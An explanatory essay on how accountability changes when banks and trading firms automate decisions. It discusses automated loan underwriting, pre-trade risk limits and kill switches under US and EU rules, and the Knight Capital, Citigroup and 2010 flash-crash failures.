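# What happens to accountability when organizations remove humans from decision chains

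## What accountability in a decision chain consists of

Accountability in automated decision-making concerns who must explain, justify and answer for a decision that an organization has handed partly or wholly to software. Banks use software to approve loans, trading firms use it to buy and sell shares, and compliance departments use it to search payments for signs of crime. Each of these decisions is part of a decision chain, which is the sequence of steps, taken by people or machines, from an input such as a loan application to an action that affects someone.

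Automation usually takes a person out of the middle of that chain. It may make the judgment faster and cheaper, but the person who made it usually did other work too, such as spotting errors or dealing with complaints, which may not have been in the job description.

### An actor, a forum and consequences

In everyday use, "accountable" can mean little more than honest or well run. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that an observer could check. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organization, must explain and justify some conduct. The forum, such as a manager, a court or an auditor, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

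Accountability requires all of these parts. A bank that publishes a description of its lending software is being transparent, but if no particular body can question the bank about it, Bovens would not call that accountability. A forum also needs standards to judge by, so *LAAF* (2026), a framework for software built on language models, counts standards of conduct as a separate element.

Some scholars think reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens sides with those who also require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He counts a ruined reputation as a sanction, and he doesn't require the forum to impose the penalty itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

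Bovens wrote about European government. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) extend his definition to software and conclude from it that anyone applying it must specify who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. They also warn that when software displaces people, it can displace their accountability too.

Accountability is easy to confuse with responsibility, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) ties to obligations defined in advance. A loan officer is responsible for checking a payslip even if nobody ever asks about it. Philosophers also use "responsibility" to mean blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three usual conditions for it: the person helped to cause the outcome, could have foreseen it and was free to act otherwise. Computers can weaken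 all three, which has led to a debate about "responsibility gaps". A forum can still demand an account from someone who is not to blame, such as the head of a department.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to suffer a penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her work, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that once someone is found liable, nobody else is held responsible, whereas accountability applies to everyone who contributed. An insurer can also pay for a loss that nobody ever explains.

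Control, finally, means having power over what happens. Accountability is one form of control, but orders, budgets and fixed rules also direct conduct, without requiring anyone to justify anything. A program that refuses every loan above $50,000 controls lending very well, but if the limit is a bad one, a person has to answer for it.

### Six jobs in one loan decision

Suppose a customer asks a bank branch for $30,000 to buy a car. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) calls the traditional way of handling this a judgmental system, in which a person decides using experience and any guidelines the lender has. The loan officer in this example does six jobs.

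- Authorize: her signature commits the bank's money, up to a limit that her superiors have set.
- Block: if the customer has no proof of income, the loan goes no further.
- Notice and stop: she sees that a salary has an extra zero, or hears that the local factory is closing, and holds back this loan and others like it.
- Challenge the method: if the guidelines keep turning away people who would repay, she can tell head office.
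- Explain to the applicant: she can give a refused customer the reason and perhaps suggest a cheaper car.
- Answer for the result: if the borrower defaults or a refused customer complains, her manager, an auditor or a regulator can ask why she decided as she did.

Only the last of these is accountability in Bovens's full sense, but it depends on the others. An officer who could not have refused the loan has little to justify, and a customer who never hears why they were refused has little basis for a complaint.

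Human officers did some of this work badly. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch student-grant office of the mid-twentieth century, where officials could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

Answering for results was no more reliable. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied the internal reports of a commercial bank whose loan officers held back bad news that reflected poorly on their own ability. When an officer expected the bank to hand a borrower to a colleague, the reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Hertzberg and colleagues attribute this to career concerns, since reporting a problem oneself did less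 damage to a career than having a successor expose it. This fits Bovens's insistence on consequences.

Software can also make better lending decisions than people. In a randomized experiment on car loans, reported in *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams found that algorithmic decisions brought 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. The gap was widest where the underwriters' interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. An assessment of automation should therefore check whether each job still gets done, without assuming that it was done well before.

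### The same loan after automation

*When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US car lenders now process loan applications. A dealer sends the application electronically, and the lender obtains a credit report. A program weighs the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the car's value, the applicant's debts and other factors, and then approves the loan, rejects it or refers it to a credit analyst. It refers an application when the terms fall outside the automatic limits or the data are inconsistent. If neither is true of the $30,000 application, no employee of the lender looks at it.

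The power to authorize has moved to whoever sets the program's thresholds. US bank supervisors treat this as a form of delegated power. The *Comptroller's Handbook*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, lists automated credit approval under "Lending Authorities". Bovens and Zouridis found the same shift in Dutch agencies, where discretion passed from the officials who met citizens to the designers who turned laws into decision trees.

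The ability to block a decision survives automation best, because a program applies its limits to every application without favoritism. But a program can't block a decision, or relent, for a reason that nobody programmed. Before the Netherlands automated its traffic fines in 1990, a driver who could show that a road sign had been missing might get a lower fine from the prosecutor. The law no longer permitted this under the new system.

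Noticing a problem and stopping is the job most likely to disappear without anyone remarking on it. The Federal Reserve observed in 2007 that a loan officer who reviews an application individually has a chance to catch inaccurate data that credit scoring does not provide. Khoei studied a larger failure to notice something, the arrival of COVID-19, at the financing arms of Nissan and Volkswagen. At both lenders, the chance that software would make the decision jumped by 16 to 24 percentage points at certain credit scores. Borrowers just above and just below such a threshold are otherwise much alike, so Khoei could compare decisions by software with decisions by people across about 180,000 loans.

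Before the pandemic, loans approved by software and by human underwriters performed equally well. Afterward, software-approved loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size, because only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within three years and the estimate applies to borderline cases, where the threshold determined which method was used. Khoei's explanation is that human underwriters anticipated trouble and made loans smaller and shorter, while the models kept applying patterns from calmer years. The loan records show the difference in terms but not the underwriters' reasons for it.

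Lenders that used both automated and human underwriting sent only modestly more loans to human underwriters once the crisis began, because they had too few of them and hiring was slow. An organization that has automated a task may not be able to return it to people when it needs to.

Challenging the method becomes harder for analysts. According to Khoei, the analyst who receives a referred application does not see all the factors behind the program's recommendation. She can overrule the program in one case, but identifying what is wrong with it in general now requires specialists with access to the model.

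When a person no longer makes the decision, nobody remembers the reasons for it, so the organization has to deliberately create another way to explain it to the applicant. The Dutch agency that collected automated traffic fines initially left its telephone number off them because its planners thought citizens should not be able to reach it.

The bank still answers for the result, but there is no longer one obvious individual to hold responsible. The people who chose the model, built it, set its thresholds and approved its use each made a small part of the decision, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can get around this by holding the whole organization or the person at the top to account, though neither approach shows which individual did what. Good records help, but someone still has to explain the decision. *Accountability Capture* (2025) points out that almost any record-keeping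 can support accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

### Degrees of human involvement

The stages of automation at the Dutch student-grant office illustrate terms that are now standard. A human is in the loop when a person must approve an output or action before it takes effect. By the early 1980s, the grant officers were in this position, accepting or rejecting decisions that the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". The term therefore describes a person's position in the chain, not how much that person checks.

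When a human is on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An example is a trader who watches a program's orders on a screen and can switch the program off. A supervisor who lacks permission to stop the system, or who would always be too late, can only watch.

Under full automation, nobody approves or watches individual decisions. The grant office reached this stage in 1986. Staff typed in the students' forms, the computer made the decision and printed the letter, and a person assessed the case only if the student formally objected.

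An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through software tools. A credit-scoring model produces a number at one point in the chain, while an agent handling the same car loan might fetch the credit report, write to the employer, draw up the contract and release the money, choosing each step based on the one before. A company can run an agent with a human in the loop, on the loop or out of the loop.

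### Testing whether a job survived

Three questions apply to each of the six jobs: is it still done after automation, who or what does it, and can an outsider compel an answer about it? It may be perfectly fine for software to do the job, as it often is for blocking. The third question sets a stricter test than Bovens's definition, which accepts a superior as a forum. It requires a customer, court, regulator or other outside party with the power to insist on an answer, because an organization that answers only to itself can decide to stop asking. The Dutch grant system passed this test on at least one point, when an administrative court rejected the designers' own reading of the travel expense rules, which they had written into the algorithm.

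Most of the evidence comes from three fields. In algorithmic trading, programs choose the timing, price and size of orders and send them to an exchange, often faster than a person could read them. Staff set the strategy and limits beforehand.

In automated credit, a statistical model turns an applicant's records into a score, and the lender's rules turn the score into an approval, a refusal or a price. The practice began in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest US banks, finance companies and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve.

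In compliance automation, software checks customers and payments against sanctions lists and looks for patterns that suggest money laundering. It raises alerts, which staff dismiss or investigate further.

These fields have had decades to discover what goes wrong, and their regulators publish enforcement orders in which they reconstruct failures in detail, sometimes down to the setting an engineer forgot to change. The fields are also unusual because the law already requires financial firms to keep records and answer questions, while a company using an AI agent to sort job applications or order supplies may not have to. Financial firms' losses are also monetary and fairly easy to count.

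Enforcement orders have their own bias, because they exist only where something failed. They can show how a control broke, but not how many other firms used the same control without trouble, so they are little help in estimating how often it works. Many are also settlements, which give the regulator's version of events without the firm admitting or denying it. The car-loan studies partly avoid the bias toward failures, because they follow ordinary lending and include loans that borrowers repaid.

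## Limits that stop an automated order before it takes effect

Trading programs send orders faster than anyone could approve them, so a firm has to decide in advance which orders are unacceptable and have software reject them. This gives software the loan officer's power to block, and financial regulators have specified in unusual detail how these checks should work.

### The path of an order

Suppose a program at a brokerage generates an order to buy 50,000 shares at $40 each, worth $2 million in total. Traders call this the parent order. Sending it at once would push the price up, so an execution program splits it into child orders of perhaps 200 shares and releases them gradually. Before a child order leaves the firm, software should run several checks on it. The sequence of checks varies between firms, and the dollar figures here are illustrative.

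1. Price: the software compares the order with the current market price. It rejects an offer to pay $400 a share, which probably means that someone misplaced a decimal point.
2. Size: it rejects any single order above a maximum, such as $100,000.
3. Repetition: it rejects apparent duplicates, and orders that add up to too much within a short time.
4. Credit: if the order belongs to a customer, the software adds it to what that customer has already bought and still has on order. It rejects the order if the total exceeds the customer's limit.
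5. Aggregate capital: if the firm is trading with its own money, the software does the same sum for the whole firm, against a limit on how much capital the firm will put at risk.

An order that passes goes to the exchange, which looks for a seller and reports any trade back. The running totals then change, and the next child order goes through the same checks.

A malfunctioning program may send a huge number of small orders, each of which looks reasonable. They will all pass the price and size checks, so only a check on repetition or on a running total can stop them.

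Each check can be a hard block, which the person or system acting cannot override, or a soft block, a warning that the person can dismiss. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision across the EU, does not consider a limit a hard block if a trader or the trading desk can lift it (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Traders should also not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones.

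### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made checks like these compulsory in November 2010, when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, often called the market access rule. It covers every broker or dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a firm's controls to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital threshold, orders outside appropriate price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. The controls must also keep unauthorized people off the trading system and give surveillance staff an immediate report of each trade.

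Each firm sets the dollar threshold that its software enforces. SEC staff described this choice as a matter of "reasonable business judgment" in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). Someone at the firm should still be ready to show why it chose that figure and how it checks that the figure remains suitable.

The firm must also keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it cannot let customers raise their own credit limits during the day. A person may do the checks only when the whole trade is manual, for example when a floor broker takes an order by telephone and writes it on a paper ticket. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, SEC staff expect automated checks instead.

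People still have to answer for the controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the firm to review at least once a year whether its controls work. The chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule and that the review took place, and the firm keeps the certificate in its official records. In Bovens's terms, the chief executive is the actor who must give an account, and the SEC is the forum.

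### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital Americas, a New Jersey brokerage, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order, traces the failure back nine years.

Knight's order router, SMARS, once had a feature named Power Peg, which sent out child orders and used a counter to stop when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, the feature would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

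In July 2012 Knight was preparing to join the New York Stock Exchange's new program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's old activation flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order. Technicians installed the new code in stages on seven servers, but one technician missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

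The first sign of trouble came about 90 minutes before the market opened on August 1. Knight's systems sent 97 emails to a group of employees, naming the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

After the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated the old code, which kept sending child orders for customer orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so other investors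 also traded at distorted prices.

Most of Knight's limits applied before orders reached the router, and the 212 customer orders were normal. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The router's price limit did not apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened, for the exchange's opening auction. An ordinary size limit would not have helped either, because the average execution was only about 100 shares.

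The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen when the market opened, but the screen did not display the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the unwanted shares came from.

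Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, and incoming orders now activated it there too.

The SEC censured Knight, fined it $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3% of what the firm had already lost. The SEC noted that either a simple second check of the installation or a procedure for reading the emails could have prevented the event.

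Knight had missed all this in its own reviews. Before the rule took effect in July 2011, employees from compliance, technology and the business units assessed the firm's controls and concluded that the controls complied with it. They mostly listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that each worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million after it accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market. Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

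In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as a separate violation. The wording was accidental, and the chief executive had not noticed it. Correct wording would not have saved the firm, because the chief executive and the eight senior employees who had signed supporting statements all believed that Knight was in compliance. Certification gives a regulator someone to question, but it does little to reveal a missing limit if the underlying review covers only existing ones.

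### How much a system can lose before it stops

Knight's loss depended on how fast the router traded, how much each trade lost and how long the fault lasted. The same quantities set an upper bound on the loss from a fault in any automated system. If the system can take at most *r* actions per minute and lose at most *m* on each, and the fault takes *t* minutes to detect and stop, the total loss is at most *r* × *m* × *t*.

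Now add a hard block that rejects any action that could take the total loss above an aggregate cap, *C*. The loss cannot exceed *C*, however long the fault lasts. Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one applies:

loss before stopping ≤ min(*C*, *r* × *m* × *t*)

Knight had no enforced cap, so only the second term applies. Its router made about 89,000 executions a minute and lost an average of $115 on each. Because these figures are averages from the event, not maximums, multiplying them by 45 minutes just reproduces the $460 million loss. They are more useful for estimating the effect of a faster response. At the same pace, Knight would still have lost about $51 million if it had stopped the router after five minutes, and about $10 million after one minute.

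A cap would have made a much bigger difference. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting shares bought and shares sold short. If they had built up evenly over the 45 minutes, they would have grown by almost $2.5 million a second, and the account would have reached its $2 million limit in about a second. If Knight had then lost 7% of that position, the same share it actually lost, the loss would have been around $140,000.

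The pace was surely uneven, and $2 million may have been too low for a limit that halts trading, since a low cap also interrupts legitimate business. But even a $100 million cap would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million on the same assumption.

When a firm sets *C*, it has to leave a margin for short sales, because a limit on positions doesn't fully limit losses. The firm can lose no more than it paid for shares it has bought, but shares it has sold short can rise in price indefinitely. The total must also include orders on their way to the exchange. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out such orders, and at the router's pace each second of delay would have added another $2.5 million.

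A properly enforced cap removes *t* from the bound, so the firm no longer depends on a person noticing the fault in time.

### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

Ten years later, Citigroup's London trading business had more limits than Knight had, and some of them worked. Two UK regulators investigated what went wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) give nearly the same account.

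On a UK public holiday, a trader needed to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

The trader checked the order's size in only one field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price feed was unavailable, the software used −1 as the price, and the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected value. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. Relying on that one field fits the pattern of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

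A pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, 65 of them hard blocks and the rest soft blocks. Only 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and overrode them without scrolling down. One soft block concerned the total value of the basket, but because of the missing price it showed only that the total could not be found. The trader then clicked "OK" in a final confirmation window that showed the remaining total, about $196 billion.

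The FCA traced how the basket shrank as it moved through Citigroup's systems:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the execution system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for execution | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during execution | 242 | $163 billion |
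| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Published accounts differ on how much reached the algorithm. The PRA gives $196 billion, the amount sent to the execution system. The FCA's press release gives $189 billion, the amount left after that system refused seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday.

The algorithm also limited the damage by spreading the sales over the rest of the day, which kept the number of actions per minute low. It sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes, or about $100 million a minute. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

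The staff responsible for noticing the problem did not help. The desk that normally watched such orders was on leave, and a team that usually monitored clients' trades was covering for it. The execution system sent the covering team 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team did not act on them, even though it was telephoning other desks and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the problem was over, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

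The trader found the mistake while checking a colleague's booking on a risk screen. The trader expected a positive position of about $1.1 billion but saw a negative one that was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded about 15 minutes after entering it. If the sales had continued at the same pace until the risk team emailed, Citigroup would have sold around $3.5 billion.

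Both regulators concluded that a hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, but the bank had not introduced it in London. Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup added the same limit in London, at $4 billion.

That limit is about 69 times the size of the order the trader meant to place. It would have stopped a $444 billion basket, but it would have let through a mistaken order for $1.4 billion, the amount Citigroup actually sold. Stopping smaller mistakes requires other limits, so Citigroup also cut the maximum for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million and blocked orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume.

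Limits can also become too loose over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock after a 5% price move. In March 2020, when COVID-19 made markets volatile, it raised the threshold to 15%, and it did not review the change until after the incident. The PRA also found that traders in another part of the equities business had changed a maximum-value setting 985 times in about a year without the approval that Citigroup's policy required. Under ESMA's definition, a limit that traders can change this way is not a hard block.

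The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018.

### Kill switches and testing in the EU rules

Citigroup was already subject to detailed rules when this happened. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its own copy after leaving the EU. Like Rule 15c3-5, it requires automatic limits on price and size. It also covers how firms test, change and shut down programs.

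RTS 6 requires firms to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange. To make this usable, a firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Separate provisions require arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself. A complete kill switch has to do both, because a faulty program left running will replace the cancelled orders.

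A kill switch cannot reverse trades that have already happened, and somebody has to decide to use it. Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes trying to repair the router, partly because nobody had told them when to disconnect it. RTS 6 therefore also requires an automatic throttle. After a trading strategy has run a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle at the right point in Knight's router could have stopped Power Peg even if nobody understood what was wrong.

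Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds, and someone independent must watch alongside the trader. Citigroup's alerts came quickly enough, which suggests that the weak point was how people responded. ESMA's 2026 guidance recommends that traders have to take an active step to dismiss a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details, and that repeated soft blocks alert the monitoring staff. At Citigroup, re-entering the details would have given the trader another chance to notice that the number was in the wrong field.

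The testing provisions address the kind of mistake Knight made. A firm must test an algorithm away from its live systems and limit how much the algorithm can trade when first released. Someone chosen by senior management must authorize each new algorithm or substantial update. The firm must also record who made each material change, who approved it and when. Every year it must test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

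Sometimes a firm wants to send an order that its own limits have blocked, perhaps because the order is unusually large. RTS 6 allows this for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, if the risk management department verifies the order and a designated individual authorizes it. The trader still cannot override the block, and the firm knows whom to ask about the exception if it turns out badly.

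Tests can still miss problems that arise between systems. According to the PRA, Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and never tested how an order moved through all of them. The mistaken basket passed through an order screen, an execution system and several monitoring tools, some of which worked as intended.

### Whether the rules reduced failures

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, as the rules require, and their self-assessments had generally improved since a similar review in 2018.

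The weaknesses were in how people managed the controls. Some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for a limit. Some compliance employees did not understand the controls well, which made it hard for them to challenge the traders. A few lists of algorithms did not record who was allowed to operate each one. Some testing was too simple or covered too few market conditions.

These findings come from a small sample and rest largely on the firms' own documents, along with meetings and a data request. The follow-up was also light. The FCA disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, that it had asked two firms for attestations (formal confirmations that they would make improvements) and had sent no further data requests since completing the review.

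Supervisors across the EU reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when they examined firms' controls on orders after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. According to ESMA, most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". In non-binding guidance published in February 2026, ESMA addressed the kind of fault that caused Knight's losses. It expects firms to check each child order and also to check that the child orders do not add up to more than the parent order. It also expects firms to allow for the risk that AI systems will generate bad trading signals, since some firms now pass AI signals to their trading programs with no human intervention.

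None of this shows that failures became less common. Knight failed about a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, and Citigroup failed more than four years after RTS 6 did, but two enforcement cases cannot establish a rate. Estimating one would require counting erroneous orders before and after a rule, or comparing similar firms with and without it. The regulators' documents contain no such count, and there is normally no public record of the orders that a firm's hard blocks stop.

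There is better evidence that limits reduce the damage from mistakes. Citigroup's hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket. It is less clear how much the regulations contributed, because firms have their own reasons to avoid losing money. The New York desk introduced its limit on baskets nine months after Knight's collapse, when US brokers had been under Rule 15c3-5 for almost two years. The London desk had no such limit for another nine years, including four under RTS 6. Fear of a similar loss, the US rule or something else could explain the timing.

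The effect on accountability is clearer, because an outside body with legal powers can now demand an explanation for a missing limit. This satisfies the strictest part of the test for whether a job survived automation. The SEC had to show only that Knight lacked controls that the rule required, not that the technician who missed a server was careless or that anyone had meant to break the law. Similarly, the UK regulators could treat the trader's typing error as only the immediate cause and hold Citigroup responsible for letting it reach the market.

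But these rules hold mainly the firm responsible for the failure. Neither the SEC's order nor the UK notices penalize an individual. If a firm has never decided who is responsible for a particular limit, as the FCA found in some cases, even its own managers may not be able to tell who should have raised the alarm.

ESMA now expects firms to record how often each limit is triggered and to use the figures when they review their controls. If supervisors collected those figures and matched them with trading losses, they could begin to tell which limits prevent accidents and which only look good in a firm's self-assessment.

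## Flash crashes and harm caused by many automated systems together

A firm's limits can stop its faulty orders, but a market can also crash when no order is faulty. In a flash crash, prices fall steeply and recover within minutes. Every program may do what its firm intended and stay within that firm's limits, while their combined effect harms investors who have never heard of those firms.

The best-documented case is the US crash of May 6, 2010, which the SEC investigated with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures market regulator. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that lets investors bet on the S&P 500 share index or protect themselves against a fall in it.

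### May 6, 2010

Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. The buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It used a program set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. People handled part of that sale, which took five hours, while the program completed this one in about 20 minutes.

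The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and rarely hold positions for long. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, also bought futures while selling shares and SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. This spread the selling to the stock market.

The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. The futures price fell about 3% in those minutes. These firms also traded nearly 140,000 contracts in the same period, over a third of the total, and the mutual fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster.

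From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, because they quickly resold what they bought. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. The price dropped another 1.7%, and the waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. This circuit breaker was designed to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. It acted when such orders threatened to move the price by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but nothing traded until an auction set a new price. The market then steadied and began to rise. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the pause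 with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports this but does not prove it. The mutual fund's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising.

A second crisis occurred in individual stocks. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically after the sudden price moves, and staff had to decide whether the data was wrong and whether it was safe to resume trading. Some firms returned with less generous prices, while others switched to manual trading and could cover only a few stocks. Some shares traded for a penny or for $100,000 because the only remaining orders were stub quotes, unrealistic placeholder prices that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote continuously.

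More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level, but over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 stocks and funds, took place at least 60% away from it. The exchanges cancelled these trades. They had chosen the 60% threshold after the event, according to SEC testimony to Congress five days later, and a sale at 59% below the 2:40 price stood. Trading firms told the regulators that they had held back partly because trades might be cancelled, since a firm that buys from one investor and sells to another could lose money if an exchange cancels only one of the trades.

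### A program that reacts to its own effect

The mutual fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But its own sales added to the volume, and so did traders reselling its contracts to one another.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose other investors trade *V* contracts a minute, and intermediaries resell each contract from the program *k* times within the minute. If the program sells *q* contracts a minute, it adds *q*(1 + *k*) to the total volume. Its sales settle at 9% of that total when

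*q* = 0.09*V* / (1 − 0.09(1 + *k*))

If *V* is 10,000 and nobody resells anything, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold four times, it sells about 1,640. With nine resales it sells 9,000, even though no additional investors have arrived to buy. Above about ten resales, the rate never settles, and the program sells more every minute until it finishes or somebody stops it. The real market was less regular, but the program there also could not distinguish new buyers from repeated resales of the same contracts.

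These orders would probably have passed checks on price, size and duplication, because the company intended to sell and each order was close to the market price. A minimum selling price for the whole program would have helped, but the company had no regulatory duty to set one, and much of the harm fell on other people. The upper bound on losses that would have been very useful to Knight Capital counts only a firm's own potential losses.

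### What the high-frequency traders did

In *The Flash Crash* (Journal of Finance, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every regular-hours E-mini transaction on May 6 and the three days before. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded a lot but held little during the day and at the close. They labeled the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

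The 16 accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, on May 6 or on the earlier days. All the intermediaries together never held more than 6,000, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. They could only pass contracts on until longer-term investors or arbitrageurs bought them.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price, second by second. During the fall, this relationship differed significantly from that of the previous days for the Market Makers, but not for the High Frequency Traders. There is therefore no sign that the fastest traders began to behave differently, although the fall lasted only about 800 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change.

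However, their normal behavior was not especially helpful. Before the crash, these accounts usually made up about 34% of the buying that filled waiting sell orders. In the last 100 contracts before a price rise, their share was almost 58%. This fits a strategy of buying from other traders before they can update their prices, and the pattern was similar on May 6. A monitor watching for unusual behavior at one of these firms might therefore have seen nothing wrong with the firm's own program.

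The study isn't fully independent of the official account. The regulators drew on an early version of the study, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

CME Group, which owns the exchange, disputed the importance of the mutual fund's sale. In a reply quoted by *CME Questions SEC-CFTC Flash Crash Conclusions* (2010), it noted that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. It also argued that futures trading had stayed more orderly than trading in SPY, whose price range within a minute was up to five times as wide at the worst point. CME Group had a commercial interest in defending its market, but the comparison suggests that the stock market had problems of its own.

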